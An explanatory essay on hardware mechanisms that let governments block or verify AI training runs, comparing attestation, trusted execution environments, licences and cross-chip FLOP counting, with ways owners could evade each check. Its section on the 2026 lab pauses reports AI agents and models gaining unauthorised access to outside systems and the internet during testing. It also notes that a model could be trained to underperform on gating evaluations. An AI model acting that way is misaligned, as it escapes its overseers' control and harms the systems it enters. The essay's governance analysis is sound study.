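# Government control over which computations AI hardware may run

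## What it means to control the availability of computing power

Availability control over AI hardware is the power of someone other than a chip's owner to decide whether a computation can run on that chip. Several researchers have proposed giving this power to governments, individually or jointly, usually to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI or to make an international agreement on AI enforceable. A forbidden computation would fail to start even if the owner wanted to run it. The hardware for this is still at an early stage. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rated off-switches embedded in chips as "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

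Commercial products already include related technologies that keep data secret or prove what software a machine has loaded. These technologies don't give a government the power to block computations, and most of the difficulty of blocking lies in developing the capabilities they lack.

### The hardware and its vocabulary

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. *AI Model Registries* (2024) gives Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google's custom TPU as examples, and says a frontier model uses tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips. "Owner" means whoever physically holds and operates the chips, including a thief or a smuggler.

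Firmware is the low-level software that runs when a chip powers on. It loads the layers above it: the operating system, often a hypervisor (a program that divides one machine into several virtual machines), and finally the application. Whoever controls a lower layer can usually interfere with everything above it.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a tag for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the tag came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since.

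In attestation, a device sends a signed report of its own state. As each piece of software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The device then signs the record of hashes with a key that traces back to a secret fused into the chip at manufacture. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software they expected. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the signature chains back to a certificate from the chip's vendor, so neither the cloud operator nor the owner can forge the report. The outsider also supplies a nonce, a number used once, so the owner cannot reuse an old report.

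A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, or change without detection. In common designs, the hardware encrypts data before sending it from the processor to memory, so the operator's system software can read only ciphertext. The H100 accelerator has its own TEE.

### Whose availability?

Information security traditionally has three aims, all of which normally protect an owner against outsiders. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the owner's data, integrity means that they cannot tamper with it, and availability means that they cannot erase it or stop the owner from computing. For example, a hospital wants its patient records to be secret, accurate and reachable, and a criminal who locks the staff out has attacked availability.

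*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) uses the triad in this ordinary sense, in which security measures ensure the "integrity, confidentiality, and availability of AI systems". But its taxonomy also treats enforcing limits on computing as part of security, and such a limit takes availability away from somebody. The two uses are compatible only if one specifies whose availability is meant.

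The clearest source is a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025), which applies the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability to the governance of computing power by dividing the triad between two parties. (A flexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposed sealed device that checks an AI chip's work against an updatable set of rules.) Under this division, the owner should be able to trust the hardware's confidentiality and integrity, while the governing authority should be able to trust its availability "regardless of what the owner tries to do", even if foreign governments are covertly helping the owner.

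*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that much past work on chip security aimed to protect users, whereas in governance "the users themselves could be attackers". Such attackers have the device on their own premises and can take their time.

An authority that wants to withhold availability can also accept a dead chip, whereas the hospital would count a dead server as a loss of availability. Dalrymple wants a chip under physical attack to "fail bricked", or become useless, and a memo on Yoshua Bengio's website (2024) likewise proposes that nobody should be able to bypass the check without making the device permanently inoperable.

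To the hardware's owner, these controls can look like sabotage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes on-chip governance as at least a government-mandated security vulnerability, and at worst a backdoor for surveillance. These complaints concern different parts of the triad. Surveillance would breach confidentiality, and Dalrymple's specification rules it out by requiring that the device work where data can flow in but not out, and that it never serve as a covert channel. The complaint about vulnerability is harder to answer. Dalrymple would allow the authority to restrict computing only under disclosed policies, which guards against secret abuse by the authority. But disclosure does little to address the warning from O'Gara and colleagues that outside attackers might also seize an enforcement mechanism and use it to disrupt legitimate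 work.

### Three controls on one training run

Suppose a company is about to train a large model on a cluster of accelerators. The memory of one of these chips holds some of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that encode what the model can do.

**Confidentiality control** keeps the weights from being read. The hardware encrypts the weights in memory, and a key server releases the decryption key only after checking the chip's attestation. If the company owns the chip, this control serves its interests. Conflict arises when the company rents the chip from an owner it distrusts, or when a government wants to keep the weights from the company that trained them. Dalrymple suggests a version of the latter in which, above some threshold, the hardware would encrypt weights during training and the developer could extract them only after the model had passed its evaluations.

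An uncooperative owner can tap the connection between processor and memory, or try side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as timing and power use. In the Plundervolt attack, researchers altered a processor's voltage to cause errors that leaked keys. The owner can also switch the protection off. The key server then withholds the key, so the owner can't read the weights, but the chip still works and the owner can train another model on it.

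**Integrity control** ensures that the report of what ran is true. The chip might attest that it loaded a certain training program, and a protected counter might record how many operations it performed. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which tells a regulator what happened, from verification, which establishes that the monitoring report is true. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly defines verification as the ability to attest to another party's actions, and says it should leave the security of the AI system intact. Both definitions cover proof but not the power to stop a computation.

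An owner who wants to cheat could try to extract the signing key or exploit the vendor's ability to certify keys. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, regards the second route as among the hardest problems, because anyone able to certify keys could in principle produce valid reports without having the chip. An easier method is to change a configuration setting that the measurement doesn't cover, which can alter how the software behaves while every hash stays the same. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system.

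The owner's easiest option is to decline to attest, which leaves the regulator without proof of what the chips are running. The regulator may suspect a violation, fine the owner or delay the next shipment of chips, but the training run continues in the meantime.

Availability control prevents a forbidden run from starting. Nobody has to see the weights, and in the simplest version nobody has to receive a report. But the mechanism must work without the owner's consent at any point. The chip must not do the forbidden work even if the owner unplugs the network, loads different firmware or opens the package. Most designs therefore make the chip depend on a signed permission, or operating licence, rather than on a command to stop, which the owner could block.

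The difference in incentives seems to me the most important part of the comparison. An attestation scheme can rely on the owner's wish to be believed. A firm that wants customers to trust it with their data, or a state that wants to reassure a rival, has a reason to keep the mechanism working. Under a block, the owner gains from every defect, so commercial success with attestation is weak evidence that a block would hold. Whoever expects an attestation can also see when it is missing, while a defeated block may leave no trace unless separate monitoring catches the run.

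A government can narrow the gap by law, for instance by denying further chips to anyone who fails to attest. That may be enough for many purposes, but people impose this penalty after the fact, and the chips already installed keep working.

### Why a trusted execution environment does not block anything

The classic descriptions of trusted execution environments (TEEs) cover integrity and confidentiality, but not control over availability. Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* describes Intel's design as aiming to provide both properties on a computer where all the privileged software may be malicious. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists data integrity, data confidentiality and code integrity as the properties TEEs provide. These protections apply to what runs inside the environment, not to what the operator does elsewhere on the machine.

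Gloria Z describes an auditor who checks the attestation of a virtual machine that runs an approved model with all the required monitoring. The operator's hypervisor then starts a second virtual machine beside it, with a different model and no monitoring. The two are properly isolated from each other, so the approved machine contains no evidence of the second, even though every attestation the auditor receives is true.

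Small leaks of this sort add up. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, in which the operator diverts 1% of the capacity:

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.01 = 10^{17} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

At that rate, the hidden work reaches $10^{24}$ FLOP in $10^{7}$ seconds, or about 116 days. That total is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose fellowship supported the research. Gloria Z calls the estimate rough, and it assumes perfect use of the chips, but it shows that even a small amount of unattested capacity, if a verifier misses it, could be enough to reach the threshold.

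On an H100, the operator doesn't need a second virtual machine. An article in ACM Queue explains that a control bit stored on the GPU sets its confidential-computing mode to on, off or a developer setting, and that an ordinary software tool can change the bit. NVIDIA describes "off" as the chip's standard operation. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* explains how to set the mode for a whole cluster or a single machine. An owner who turns the mode off loses the protection and the ability to attest to it, but keeps the computing power.

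Nvidia's software contains one gate, tied to attestation, that can block use of a GPU. The company's guide to secure operations describes a "ready-state" that records whether the infrastructure has passed its attestation requirements. If someone clears it afterwards, the GPU's driver fails to load. The people running the system administer this gate, so it helps a careful operator but does not constrain a hostile one.

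O'Gara and colleagues raise the possibility of chips that execute programs only inside the TEE. This would remove the unprotected mode, but the owner could still load a forbidden training program, and the chip would run it and attest to it accurately. Blocking that program would also require a mechanism that checks it against a rule the owner cannot change and stops the chip if the program breaks the rule.

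CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, sketched a security module that would check that a chip's firmware, software and, where one applied, operating licence were valid and up to date, and would block the chip from operating if they were not. Secure Boot, a feature of personal computers, is a familiar precedent. It checks the signature on the firmware and prevents the machine from starting if the check fails. In both cases the integrity check also controls availability, because hardware that fails it cannot run. Whether a government holds that control depends on who sets the conditions and whether the owner can switch the check off.

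### What a block needs to know

Stopping a chip unconditionally requires comparatively little information about the work it is doing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that authorises or blocks the chip as a whole, and leaves permission for particular models or workloads to future research. A government would more often want a conditional rule, such as requiring approval for training runs above a certain size. To enforce such a rule, the chip must measure something about its workload, and it can apply the rule only as accurately as it makes that measurement.

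Existing chips already have performance counters, which record arithmetic operations, memory traffic and data sent between chips. Engineers use them for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset them. They call for secure meters that the user can reset only under set conditions, such as the renewal of a licence. The meters must be secure even if the component that makes the decision is protected, because that component will still reach the wrong answer if it receives corrupted readings. An accurate count on one chip also does not show the size of a run spread over ten thousand chips.

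Confidentiality can interfere with measurement. NVIDIA says the H100 disables all its performance counters when an operator turns on confidential mode, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. The setting that best protects the weights therefore removes the readings that a conditional block might have used. Encryption causes a similar problem for outside inspectors, because it can hide a forbidden training run as effectively as a permitted one.

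One response is to put the checker inside the protected boundary. In the flexHEG design, as Ansari describes it, a separate "guarantee processor" sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. It can apply the rule without sending the data to anyone. O'Gara and colleagues consider this an advantage of on-chip enforcement because regulators would need to collect less information.

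In exchange, the owner must accept a processor that has access to everything and enforces someone else's rules. The authority needs assurance that the owner has not altered the checker, and the owner needs assurance that the checker neither leaks data nor enforces undisclosed rules. A conditional block that respects secrecy therefore requires hardware that can guarantee the checker's integrity to both sides, even though only one side holds the hardware.

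## Deciding whether a government needs to block computations in hardware

Putting a permission check into every AI accelerator would take years and would burden every owner, including the many who never attempt anything forbidden. A government should first find out whether an easier measure could stop the same computations. The argument that easier measures fall short has four premises:

1. Some computations could do harm so quickly, or harm so lasting, that a later penalty would be useless.
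2. Some owners do not fear penalties, or are beyond the reach of anyone who could impose them.
3. Thieves and smugglers can supply such owners with chips, whatever the law on sales.
4. Rival states may want to limit AI through an agreement that does not rest on trust.

Suppose a government orders the owner of 10,000 accelerators to stop a training run, and the owner refuses. In the first case, the chips are in a domestic data centre at a known address. In the second, they are at an unknown site abroad.

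The size of the cluster gives a rough idea of how long the government has. The European Union's AI Act, as Ansari explains, presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. If each chip can perform $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and puts 40% of that to use, the run reaches the threshold after

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

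or about 29 days. The 40% is an assumption, and a model doesn't become dangerous at the moment it crosses a legal line. But a measure that takes a year to work would clearly be too slow for this run, while one that takes a day might be fast enough.

### Harm that comes before the penalty

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" that would make dangerous training technically infeasible as well as illegal. They compare it to payroll tax, which employers withhold from wages so that nobody has to collect it from employees afterwards. They would base the limit on the amount of computing because an authority can apply such a limit before a model shows any dangerous ability, though they admit that the amount of computing is only a proxy for risk.

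The harm could be lasting, because a trained model is a file, and once people have copied it to machines around the world, no fine will remove the copies. There is less evidence that the harm could be fast, though some emerged in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes agents that compromised another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A rule that applied only to released models could have missed such events, since companies test models before releasing them. But neither account suggests permanent damage, and a limit on the size of training runs would not have helped, because the incidents occurred during tests.

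Some harmful computations are also small. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten adversarial training examples compromised a model's safety training for less than $0.20. Any block that allows everyday work would also allow a computation this small. The premise about fast or lasting harm therefore supports blocking a computation only if it is both dangerous and large, and the evidence about those computations is still mostly forecasts.

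### Owners who stopped themselves

The best recent evidence on how the owners of large clusters behave comes from the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on 28 August under new security requirements. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times'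 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks that a model trains on, for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training, but some environments still needed manual review.

More than 1,200 staff of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the letter, which the blog thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they write that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government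 to support an international effort to develop such tools, in language that Fortune (2026) called careful and slightly vague. Anthropic, some of whose senior leaders signed, wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". That could mean blocks in chips, but it could equally mean inspections.

None of this shows what would happen if an owner resisted. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop, and they decided which work to halt and what would justify resuming it. There is some evidence that such companies also obey governments. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. So far, an official order seems to be enough for developers like these.

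Voluntary promises are less reliable than laws. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. But if a government knows where to find a company, it can replace an abandoned promise with a law and enforce that law with fines and police.

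The pauses suggest that a hardware control should be able to block some workloads without stopping others. OpenAI reviewed its workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and gave priority to safety and alignment work. While its largest run was on hold, it used smaller runs to check its safeguards. A switch that turned off whole chips would have stopped these checks too.

In the incidents behind the pauses, models escaped their limits against their owners' wishes. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for a control in the chip that "sits below the model's reach". An owner could operate such a control and would have good reason to keep it working, so this proposal differs from giving a government power over the owner.

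### Smuggled chips and distrustful states

The premise that chips are being smuggled is the easiest to support. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) reported that smuggling was already happening and could grow significantly. CNAS proposed operating licences partly for owners found to have acquired chips in breach of an export agreement, and partly for owners who refuse legally required verification. It is less certain that smugglers could gather enough chips for a dangerous run, or that those chips would contain a licence mechanism.

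The premise about agreements between states is true, but it doesn't by itself justify blocking computations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side betrays the other although both would gain from cooperating. Verification can make cooperation possible by showing each side whether the other complies. They point out that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control towards the end of the Cold War, and eventually helped to produce the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. But that treaty didn't give either side a switch to disable the other's missiles, so the example supports only verification.

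Blocking computations in hardware also requires states to trust whoever makes the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider having one bloc of countries build the protective enclosures for another bloc's chips. They would not let a rival bloc build the processor that applies the rules, because it could hide flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict the other bloc's chips. One of their alternatives is to pass everything through two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if the outputs disagree. This protects against a forged approval, but it would presumably let either bloc stop the device by making its own processor disagree. A state that accepted such chips would worry less about secret violations and more about losing its computing power in a crisis.

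### Less intrusive means

Governments and companies could use several measures that don't require a permission check in the chip. The timings below are rough judgements based on how each measure works.

| Measure | Who operates it | How soon it could stop a run | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties and reporting | Regulators and courts | Weeks to years, if the owner gives in | Nothing directly |
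| Refusal by cloud providers | Companies that rent out chips | Minutes to hours | The customer's other rented work |
| On-site inspection | National or international inspectors | Days to weeks to find the run; someone else must stop it | Little, though it may expose secrets |
| Cutting power | Grid operators and police | Minutes to days, depending on backup supplies | Everything else in the building |
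| Refusing to sell chips | Exporting governments and sellers | Never, if the owner already has the chips | Lawful work by the buyers they refuse |
| Limiting links between chips | Chip designers, or inspectors on site | Before it starts, if the limit is already in place | Other large computations, such as scientific simulations |

**Reporting** depends on the owner's honesty, and **penalties** depend on the owner having something the government can take away. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the United States all relied on computing figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. The US reporting order lasted from 2023 until its revocation in January 2025. In the domestic example, the owner has openly refused, so the government already knows about the run, and heavy daily fines might end it within the month. An owner abroad with no assets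 in the country could ignore such fines.

**Refusal by cloud providers** is already common, through suspending accounts or restricting a customer's access to accelerators. Providers' billing systems record much of what they would need to decide when to refuse, such as chip-hours and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Three firms dominate cloud computing outside China, according to the University of Cambridge's *Aim policies at 'hardware' to ensure AI safety, say experts*, so a few companies could close off much of the rental market. A determined customer can still split the work among providers or look for one in a less strict country. In both versions of the example, however, the owner holds the chips, so no provider can refuse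 service.

**On-site inspection** could begin immediately where the owner or the host state allows it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. They argue that such access can often substitute for verification technologies that do not exist yet. But inspectors can only find violations, not stop them. If a domestic owner locks them out, they can return with a court order and the police, which amounts to seizing the site. Abroad, they need to know where the data centre is and have the host government's consent. Scher and Thiergart expect hidden data centres to be difficult to detect, and recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead.

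**Cutting power** gets less attention in the literature. Ansari's 20 mechanisms include monitoring electricity consumption but not switching it off, so this assessment rests mostly on how data centres work. AI supercomputers with tens of thousands of chips draw dozens of megawatts, according to the University of Cambridge, so 10,000 chips might need about ten megawatts. A domestic grid operator could disconnect such a site within minutes of an order. The owner would probably have batteries and diesel generators, and might have a gas-fired plant, but the police can stop fuel deliveries or enter the building and open the circuit breakers.

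Training software regularly saves its progress, so a power cut destroys only the work since the last save. To stop the training for good, the government would have to keep the power off or remove the chips. The owner could smuggle out the half-trained model, but would then need another large cluster to finish it. Cutting the power also stops the computing of any other customers in the building, which could be serious if one of them is a hospital. At a site used only for a single training run, this harm is small, and cutting the power may well be enough.

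None of this works at the unknown site abroad, because the government doesn't know which supply to cut and can't give orders to a foreign utility. Infrared imaging can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, but Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study measures how often such readings would raise a false alarm. If the site is found and the host government helps, the case becomes much like the domestic one. If the host refuses, the remaining options are sanctions, sabotage and military force. Sabotage or military force could start a conflict based only on a suspicion.

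**Refusing to sell chips** might have kept the owner from assembling the cluster, but it does nothing about 10,000 chips that are already running. It also burdens lawful buyers. CNAS argues that export controls must be broad to be effective, and that broad controls hurt American firms and alienate partner countries. A buyer whom the United States would otherwise refuse could be better off if allowed to buy a chip that needs a licence. This is one of the better arguments for hardware blocks because it compares them with a sales ban instead of unrestricted ownership.

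**Limiting the links between chips** would hinder large training runs, because the chips in them constantly exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The 10,000 chips would become about 78 such groups. Each group could still answer text queries, but the groups could not efficiently exchange gradients, the corrections that training computes at each step. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access, monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to anyone's code.

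An unmonitored owner could reconnect the cables. A limit inside the chip would be harder to remove, but it would itself be a form of availability control, and Ansari rates it "speculative", the lowest of four levels of readiness. Both versions are becoming less effective as developers learn to train over slower connections.

### Objections to blocking

The accelerators that train language models can also simulate molecules and forecast the weather, so a block that misidentifies a workload will stop lawful work. Supporters respond by proposing narrower restrictions. Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics chips, and the report that University of Cambridge summarises suggests excluding small-scale and non-AI computing. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* suggests slowing chips by degrees, and only when necessary. These ideas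 would protect gamers and small laboratories, but they would do less for a weather centre with thousands of the restricted accelerators, which would still need someone else's permission to run its forecasts.

The power to block could also expand, and features that supporters advertise would make this easier. CNAS imagines the government deploying new export rules through a simple software update, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants devices that can adapt to "evolving policy needs". Once the mechanism is in the chip, a government needs only a new rule to forbid something new. IFP wants public designs that independent experts can search for backdoors, but this would not prevent a legislature from openly widening the rules. Protection against that has to come from the law and from dividing the power among several authorisers.

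Gomes objects that restrictions move activity to places where nobody can supervise it. When users lose access to AI and have no supervised alternative, he expects them to turn to informal channels, offshore providers and illicit supply chains. This objection applies less to a block in the chip than to a cloud provider's refusal, because the block stays with the chip wherever it goes. But users could still move their work to chips without the block, so a block that covered only some manufacturers might mainly help the others.

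### Whether verification would be enough

People who want better hardware for verification pose the most direct challenge to blocking. IFP compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers couldn't reliably tell how far a car had travelled. It proposes using flexHEG's guarantee processor to let developers prove claims about their models, with enforcement as an option. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also treats enforcement as optional, and leaves open whether the owner, a group of states or someone else would set the rules.

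Harack and colleagues test how far verification could go under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do, that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover it. They conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme involves installing specialised verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could run tests without revealing secrets.

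This is a strong case against making blocks the default. Hardware blocks are not obviously closer to being ready than verification. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Verification would give two states that want to reassure each other most of what they need, without letting either one shut down computing in the other's economy.

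Verification works through detection, however, and someone must then respond. It is enough only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where the terms are the time needed to notice the violation, the time needed to stop it, and the time the run needs to do serious harm. Suppose that the harm in the example would begin after 29 days. In the domestic data centre, inspectors might notice the run within a week, and the police could shut it down a few days later. At the unknown site, detection could take longer than the whole run, and a foreign government might never respond.

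A government doesn't have to decide right away whether to block computations. Under IFP's proposal, the same guarantee processor could verify claims first and enforce rules later, so the government could use the verification stage to learn whether the gap between detection and response is a real problem. Opponents of blocking have reason to be wary of this plan, since most of the equipment for a block would already be in place.

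### When a hardware block would add something

In the domestic data centre, a hardware block would save the government some time and perhaps avoid a confrontation on site. That is a small benefit in return for putting a permission check in every chip. If a government cannot enforce a court order at a known address within a month, new chips are unlikely to solve that problem.

A hardware block could stop the run at the foreign site, which none of the other measures can do. If the chips needed a renewed licence to operate, an authority wouldn't have to find them. But it would need to know which chips to refuse, either from a register of owners or by requiring each applicant to show who and where they are. Otherwise the owner could apply under a false name and continue the run.

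The chips would also have to contain the mechanism, and the owner must not be able to replace them with ungoverned ones. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register older AI chips and prevent anyone from secretly stockpiling them. They accept that small amounts of computing would probably escape control, but argue that the most powerful models could still be controlled. Their argument holds only if dangerous runs continue to need large clusters. It also depends on how soon the mechanism is introduced, because every accelerator sold before then adds to the ungoverned stock. If the owner in the example had already bought all 10,000 chips by then, a block would have no effect at either site.

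## Defining a limit that a chip can enforce

Laws usually define what they forbid by its purpose or danger. For example, a law might forbid a model that helps people build weapons or one that its developer can't control. An accelerator has no information about either. It multiplies arrays of numbers, moves the results in and out of memory, and exchanges data with other chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a chip cannot observe malicious intent, and that many safety properties are still too vague for a device to test automatically when the owner is trying to defeat the test. Someone therefore has to translate the legal aim into a quantity that hardware can measure, and any limit on that quantity will cover some harmless work and miss some dangerous work.

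### Candidate rules

| Rule | What the hardware must measure | What it wrongly blocks | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | Whether the chip's permission is valid | All lawful work on the chip | Nothing on that chip |
| Location | Rough distance from trusted landmarks | Lawful work at a site that cannot reach a landmark | Forbidden work at a permitted site |
| Number of linked chips | Which chips exchange data | Large scientific simulations | Long runs on small clusters |
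| Bandwidth between chips | How fast data leaves a chip or group | Simulations that need fast links | Training methods that exchange little data |
| Total FLOP | Operations by every chip that contributed to a result | Large but harmless models | Small but dangerous models |
| Required evaluation | Which model is in training, and its test score | Harmless models that score too high | Dangers that the test does not cover |
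| Licence for runs with stated properties | Whether a run has those properties | Lawful runs whose licence arrives late | Runs whose owner hides the properties |

The complete stop and the location rule are the easiest limits to define because neither depends on the workload, but this also means that neither can block some workloads while allowing others. A chip that stops working when it is far from a trusted landmark can still train any model its owner chooses when it is close to one, including a model for a customer who rents the chip from abroad.

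Rules based on cluster size depend on how fast a cluster can compute, but a slower cluster can reach the same total by running for longer. As Ansari describes it, the former US reporting order covered clusters that exceeded $10^{20}$ operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example, with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each, reach only $10^{19}$ FLOP per second together, well below that line, but would still pass the EU's training threshold in a month. Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, which affect how well a cluster can train. They find these measures too complex and variable for a clear trigger and would keep them for secondary checks.

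A limit on cluster size is still useful as a fallback. The flexHEG proposal includes simple "baseline" rules that a device could revert to when its licence or full set of rules expires. If the baseline allowed small clusters, an owner whose licence had lapsed could keep running small jobs.

A required evaluation comes closest of all these rules to measuring danger. A flexHEG device could interrupt training at intervals, run a standard test, and refuse to continue if the model scored above a set level. But the developer could train the model to do badly on the test, and the flexHEG proposal describes defending against this as a very difficult open problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that a test can't reveal a danger nobody has thought of.

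When a licence covers runs with stated properties, a person judges whether to allow them, and the hardware only has to confirm that a run matches its description. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the developer declare every operation and data transfer, while the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample and compares the results. Some models have operations whose data destinations are set only during the run, so the developer would have to declare those operations one by one.

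Petrie and Aarne estimate that one accelerator in such a scheme might produce 10 kilobytes of records per second, or a gigabyte per second for 100,000 accelerators. No single device could keep a full copy for long, so the devices would need to summarise the records as they went. Total FLOP is one of the few properties of a run that they could summarise easily.

### Why a cap on each chip does not cap a run

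Suppose a government wants to stop any training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example, each sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, took about 29 days to reach that total, with each chip performing $10^{21}$ FLOP. The simplest way to enforce the limit seems to be to build a counter into every chip and stop the chip when the count reaches $10^{21}$ FLOP.

But the owner could use 20,000 chips. Each one would then perform $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, and the run would finish in about two weeks with half of every chip's allowance unused. If the owner used the full allowance, the cluster could perform $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, twice the intended limit. The cap would also stop people it was never meant to stop. A weather centre that ran its chips at the same rate would use up the allowance in 29 days, even if it ran only small jobs.

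Lowering the per-chip cap wouldn't help, because constraining a run on 100,000 chips would require a cap of $10^{20}$ FLOP per chip, which a chip doing ordinary work would use up in about three days. Capping a run requires counting the computation across all of its chips.

The figure for each chip's speed is also uncertain. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud providers could help to regulate AI, estimates that $10^{26}$ operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. That implies roughly $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per chip, about half the rate in the example. At that speed, the 29 days would become 54. A regulator who knows only how many chips somebody used, and for how long, could easily misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two. The paper therefore distinguishes a theoretical estimate, based on the available hardware, from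 an empirical one, based on measurements such as how busy the chips were.

### Counting across chips

Petrie and Aarne's method for counting across chips relies on a component they call the Interlock. It sits between the accelerator and the network, so all data passes through it on the way in or out. Each Interlock needs a reliable count of the work done by its own accelerator, but the hard part is combining these counts.

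Simple addition overcounts FLOP when chips pass data back and forth. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so the error would grow very quickly.

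The solution is to keep a separate entry for every source:

1. The owner turns each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Its Interlock creates a new session identifier and sets the count for that session to zero.
2. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the Interlock puts its whole log at the front of the message.
3. The receiving Interlock adds any sources it does not have yet. For a source already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

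If $L_i(s)$ is the count that Interlock $i$ holds for source $s$, then after a message from $j$

$$L_i(s) \leftarrow \max\{L_i(s),\, L_j(s)\}, \qquad T_i = \sum_s L_i(s)$$

where $T_i$ is the total FLOP that could have influenced the data on chip $i$. Taking the maximum works because each count can only rise, so the higher figure is the more recent one. In the example, A now holds 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, and the total is correct. The log is also small, at roughly 30 megabytes for a million sources.

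With a limit of $10^{25}$ on $T_i$, the owner can no longer get around it by adding chips. A cluster of 20,000 chips would reach the limit after two weeks instead of four, and would then have to stop.

The method needs a correction for long messages. An accelerator might keep computing while it sends one, and this later work could affect the end of the message without appearing in the log at the start. Petrie and Aarne propose that the Interlock add an allowance for this work in advance and stop the message if the accelerator exceeds it.

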